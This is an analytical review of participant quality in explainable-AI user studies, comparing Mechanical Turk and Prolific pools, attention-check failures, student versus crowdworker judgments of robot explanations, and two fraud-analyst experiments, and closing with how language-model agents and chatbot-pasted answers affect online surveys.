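Cuskley and Sulik cite research in which about 60% of unfiltered Mechanical Turk workers gave acceptable data, and say that Webb and Tangney's 2.6% is more than ten times too low. Part of that gap comes from the inflated denominator they object to, but even among people who finished, Webb and Tangney's rate was still about six times lower than the usual one.

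The individual rules differ in how much they reveal about Mechanical Turk. The consent quiz had a 40% failure rate, but people skim consent forms in laboratories too, where 25% to 45% fail such questions. About 10% failed the attention checks, compared with 14% to 28% in person. This second comparison is biased in Mechanical Turk's favor because the quiz had already removed many careless readers, as Cuskley and Sulik acknowledge in a footnote.

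The response-time rule is harder to defend. Total time can't distinguish someone who spent two hours on the survey while distracted from someone who opened the page, had lunch and then answered carefully. The survey also took up to 50 minutes, although guidelines for online surveys recommend at most 20. Cuskley and Sulik estimate that it paid about $6. Many people may have rushed because the task was long and badly paid.

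The last rule was the harshest, removing about 82% of the people who reached it. Participants had to write 20 sentences about themselves, and Webb and Tangney rejected answers that seemed nonsensical, contradictory, or repeated across participants. Some repeated sentences were about getting married or buying a car, which are common plans for people in their early twenties. A few shared sentences are not strong evidence of copying, though several identical sets of ten would be.

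Cuskley and Sulik are right that the data don't show that only 14 respondents were human. Their claim that better design would have prevented most of the losses is plausible but untested, because they did not run a shorter, better-paid version of the survey. They also had no raw data, so they couldn't tell how many of the 63 people were bored, careless or unable to write English well. By their own figures, about 40% of unfiltered workers give unacceptable data, a serious problem for anyone who recruits without further screening. They recommend small pilots, and a pilot with 30 people would have yielded at most one usable participant, so Webb and Tangney could have stopped there.

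Human respondents can also give useless data. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman reports that apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and answered surveys for money. Litman also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker accounts. An approval rating belongs to an account, so a buyer would presumably get the rating too.

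### What a 22% failure rate consists of

Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, tested workers who should have been among the best on the platform. All 564 were in the United States, held Amazon's "Masters" status, and had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rating of at least 98%. The survey paid over $22 an hour by the researchers' estimate. Even so, 126 people (22.3%) failed at least one of three checks:

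- a logic check, with statements such as "I would rather eat a piece of fruit than a piece of paper"
- an honesty check, with statements such as "I applied sufficient attention while completing this study"
- a time check, which people failed if they took less than 70% of the expected time.

To pass the first two checks, people had to choose "strongly agree" on a seven-point scale every time. Choosing "agree" counted as a failure.

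Saravanos and colleagues don't say how many people failed each check, but the numbers can be estimated from the correlations they report. About 113 people failed the honesty check, 38 the logic check and 2 the time check, with about 25 failing both the honesty and logic checks. So most of the 126 failed because they did not strongly agree that they had paid enough attention. The honesty check would exclude a conscientious person who felt they could have tried harder, but not someone who ticked "strongly agree" for every item. Failing the logic check is better evidence of carelessness, and only about 7% of participants failed it.

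People who reported more experience with the technology the survey covered were more likely to pass the checks. If that held in a study of explanations, excluding those who failed would leave fewer novices. But some of the link could come from people who choose the top of every scale, since they would both report more experience and pass.

### Mechanical Turk and Prolific

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), the most recent comparison of platforms, ran a series of surveys with 250 people in total and found that the share of responses written with a language model ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The surveys varied in length and instructions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be sampling error. Asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data.

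Prolific does not perform best on every measure. In Matsuura and colleagues' phishing study, far fewer Prolific users were dishonest, but 41% of the Prolific sample missed a trap item. In studies that Cuskley and Sulik cite, Mechanical Turk workers vetted by the recruitment service CloudResearch gave data as good as Prolific's, and sometimes better. Those studies predate the spread of chatbots, so the vetting may work less well now.

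Differences between older and newer explanation studies can reflect a change of recruitment platform. If a Mechanical Turk study from 2019 found no benefit from explanations and a Prolific study from 2026 found one, the explanations may have improved, or the participants may have been more careful.

### The same robots, seen by students and crowdworkers

Attentive people from different pools can also interpret the same explanation differently. In *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared 96 students on a university AI course with 53 Mechanical Turk workers who reported knowing nothing about programming or AI. The students averaged 4.7 out of 5 on a knowledge test, and the workers averaged 0.9.

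Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots took identical actions and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons in ordinary language, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of unlabelled numbers. The numbers were Q-values, the learning algorithm's estimates of how good each possible move was, so they showed which move the robot rated highest but not why.

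Participants ranked the robots on five qualities and explained each ranking in writing. The students ranked the robot that gave reasons above both others on every quality. The workers also tended to put it first, but friendliness was the only quality on which they clearly preferred it to the robot that announced its moves. The groups differed most in how they compared the other two robots. The table shows which of those two each group ranked significantly higher.

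| | Students | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | no clear difference | announced moves |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | no clear difference | announced moves |
| Understandability | announced moves | announced moves |
| Friendliness | announced moves | announced moves |
| Intelligence | numbers | no clear difference |

Both groups read too much into the numbers, for different reasons. Many students thought they could use them to diagnose the robot's mistakes, although few worked out what the numbers meant. Some workers took their own confusion as a sign of the robot's ability. One who did not understand the output wrote, "I deemed it to be intelligent". The workers also used the announcements to confirm that the robot was doing what it said, a use Ehsan and colleagues had not intended.

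A team that tested only students would have concluded that raw numbers make a robot seem more intelligent than plain announcements do, but it would not have concluded this from crowdworkers alone. With either group, it would have favoured the robot that gave reasons.

The study can't show that knowledge of AI caused the differences, because the students and workers probably also differed in age, reasons for taking part and interest in the subject. The screening deliberately widened the contrast by excluding people with a little knowledge of AI, so two unscreened samples would probably differ less. The study also measured participants' impressions, not whether they could predict what a robot would do or catch its mistakes.

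*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Zöller and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, provides some evidence about understanding. It tested explanations of an automated machine-learning system on 36 people with varied expertise and reports that only the machine-learning experts came to understand the learning process better.

### Does users' knowledge explain conflicting findings?

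*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) argues that many contradictions between explanation studies arise because participants had different levels of knowledge. Its main example is automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI's recommendation over one's own judgement, which is closely related to overreliance.

They sorted the studies by who took part. All five that used Mechanical Turk workers found automation bias. Among nine with domain experts, five found it and four did not. Two of those five gave the experts tasks unlike their real work, and the evidence in the other three was weaker. (Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies with automation bias in all, but the groups they describe add up to ten.)

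The pattern fits their argument, but it rests on few studies. If the pool made no difference, all five Mechanical Turk studies would still fall among the ten positive ones about 13% of the time. The tasks also differed, since the crowdworkers had no stake in their decisions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, while most of the experts worked on cases like those in their jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche themselves suggest that the crowdworkers lacked an incentive to review the AI's advice properly, which is a different explanation from lack of knowledge.

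For direct evidence, they cite one study that they say compared domain experts with crowdworkers. In that study, *Task Supportive and Personalized Human-Large Language Model Interaction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), eight college students and eight crowdworkers used a version of ChatGPT with added features, such as suggested prompts, for tasks they had chosen themselves. Only six of the 16 participants completed the tasks they had planned.

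On short tasks, the students took about one in five of their prompts from the system's suggestions, while the crowdworkers took all of theirs. But these averages come from seven student tasks and three crowdworker tasks, and the students were not domain experts. Ziadeh and Knoche have a reasonable hypothesis, but it has almost no direct support so far. They recommend repeating earlier studies with different groups of users, which would be the right way to test it.

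### Few studies repeated in another pool

Researchers rarely repeat the same experiment with a different pool of participants. Senoner and colleagues came closest when they had factory workers and crowdworkers inspect the same circuit boards, and they found that heatmaps helped both groups. Other comparisons changed more than the participants. Zimmermann and colleagues also changed the design when they moved their laboratory study online, and the debate experiments gave vetted judges and ordinary crowdworkers different debates.

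Some studies test very few specialists, probably mainly because specialists are expensive and hard to recruit. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* found several papers that had tested only two or three domain experts. With so few people, a second study may get a different answer even from the same pool.

### Three fraud analysts, two conclusions

Two studies on payment fraud show how much results can change while the participants stay the same. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested three professional fraud analysts as they reviewed real online purchases. The analysts first saw only the details of each transaction, then also a model's risk score, and finally an explanation listing the six factors that most influenced the score. The explanations came from three methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

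Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, recruited the same three analysts for a second experiment, with transactions that were new to each of them. They made the task more realistic in several ways:

- 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, the true rate among cases sent for review, instead of 50%.
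- Analysts could pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague as well as approve or reject it.
- The main outcome was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.
- Two new conditions showed explanations made of random or irrelevant factors.

The table gives accuracy and average time per decision in both experiments, and lost revenue in the second.

| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
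|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| The same, with LIME | 58.6% | 50 s | 83.2% | 58 s | 11.6% |
| The same, with SHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 67 s | 9.7% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 s | 80.9% | 66 s | 10.0% |
| The same, with random factors | – | – | 82.7% | 56 s | 9.0% |
| The same, with irrelevant factors | – | – | 81.2% | 62 s | 9.7% |

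The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment (p = 0.08, against a threshold of 0.10) but raised it by almost 6 points in the second (p = 0.03). Screening can't have caused this reversal, because the same three people took part in both experiments.

The evidence for explanations also weakened in the second experiment. In the first, explanations seemed to recover most of the accuracy that analysts had lost when they were shown the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. In the second, explanations did not significantly change accuracy or the amount of revenue lost, and they slowed the analysts down. Explanations made of random factors did about as well as real ones. The analysts still felt more confident with real explanations. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME,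 compared with 24% with the score alone.

The new outcome measure matters because accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value. Rejecting a legitimate one costs less, because half of those customers pay another way and only 10% take their future business elsewhere, which is worth three times the purchase:

cost of a wrong rejection = 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the purchase.

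When 85% of transactions are legitimate, an analyst who approved every transaction would be more accurate than the real analysts were in any condition, but would let every fraud through.

The analysts must have made decisions differently in the second experiment, because the lower fraud rate alone would not have reversed the results. If they had caught the same share of frauds and wrongly rejected the same share of legitimate purchases as in the first experiment, but only 15% of transactions had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been about 77% with details only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. The score would still have looked harmful and the explanations helpful.

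The participants may have adapted to the more realistic mix of cases, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, or learned from the first experiment how to use the score. Chance is also a plausible explanation. The first experiment's two main results, the harm from the score and the recovery with explanations, both depend on the 51% accuracy in one condition with 200 transactions. If that figure was unusually low by chance, both results would disappear.

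The second experiment is better evidence about this company's system, since it used more cases and a more realistic task. Hiring professionals made the results more relevant, but the experiment still tested only three people, too few for stable results. They also saw the conditions in nearly the same order, so practice and boredom could have affected the comparison.

### Language models that answer surveys

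Researchers who recruit crowdworkers now have to consider whether a respondent is a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that gave coherent, plausible answers to whole surveys. It passed 99.8% of attention checks and got past logic puzzles and questions designed to expose non-human respondents. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human.

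That result shows what automated respondents can do, but not how common they are in real samples. Evidence from 2026 suggests that they are rare, at least on Prolific. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a study that compared Prolific respondents with 240 runs of AI agents. 98% of the Prolific respondents passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of the agent runs. If agents among the Prolific respondents passed as often as those in the test, they made up at most 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4% of the sample, even if everyone who failed was an agent. More capable agents could pass more often, and so be more common than this estimate implies.

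Other evidence supports this. Xu and Malkin found no participants who had let an AI agent operate the browser for them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) also describes such submissions as "routinely approved" in its title. If researchers approve these submissions, the participants who submit them keep high approval ratings, so a minimum approval rating, the most common screening rule in explanation studies, won't exclude them.

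Some of the reassurance about automated respondents comes from people with ties to Prolific, which has a stake in the answer. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and later papers overstate the problem and confuse separate risks. They disclose that one of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study whose answer is "not yet". Two of the study's authors work for Prolific. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher who was not involved in the study, called it "rigorous" but said the broader problem was coordinated fraud by humans, who sometimes use language models.

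People who paste in a chatbot's answers seem to be more common than fully automated respondents, judging by Xu and Malkin's figures. Prolific now offers automatic detection of AI-written text. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), researchers turned it on and read all the open answers themselves. They kept two of their 200 participants who had missed one of three attention checks, because their answers were coherent and the detector had not flagged them.

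Ordinary attention checks are a poor defence against automated respondents. *Generative Gap Filling* included one partly to filter out bots, and it removed 34 of the 501 responses. If agents are as rare as the video check suggests, and pass written checks as easily as Westwood's did, nearly all of those 34 were people. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 with 20 agents, a check that fails 7% of people and almost no agents would remove about 69 people, raising the agents' share of the sample from 2.0% to 2.1%.

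Chatbots can also shrink the measured effect of explanations, because participants who see an AI's advice without an explanation can ask a chatbot for one. They may be more likely to do this than participants whom the study gives an explanation. Excluding everyone whom a detector flags would then be a post-treatment exclusion, and it could remove more people from the comparison group than from the group with explanations.
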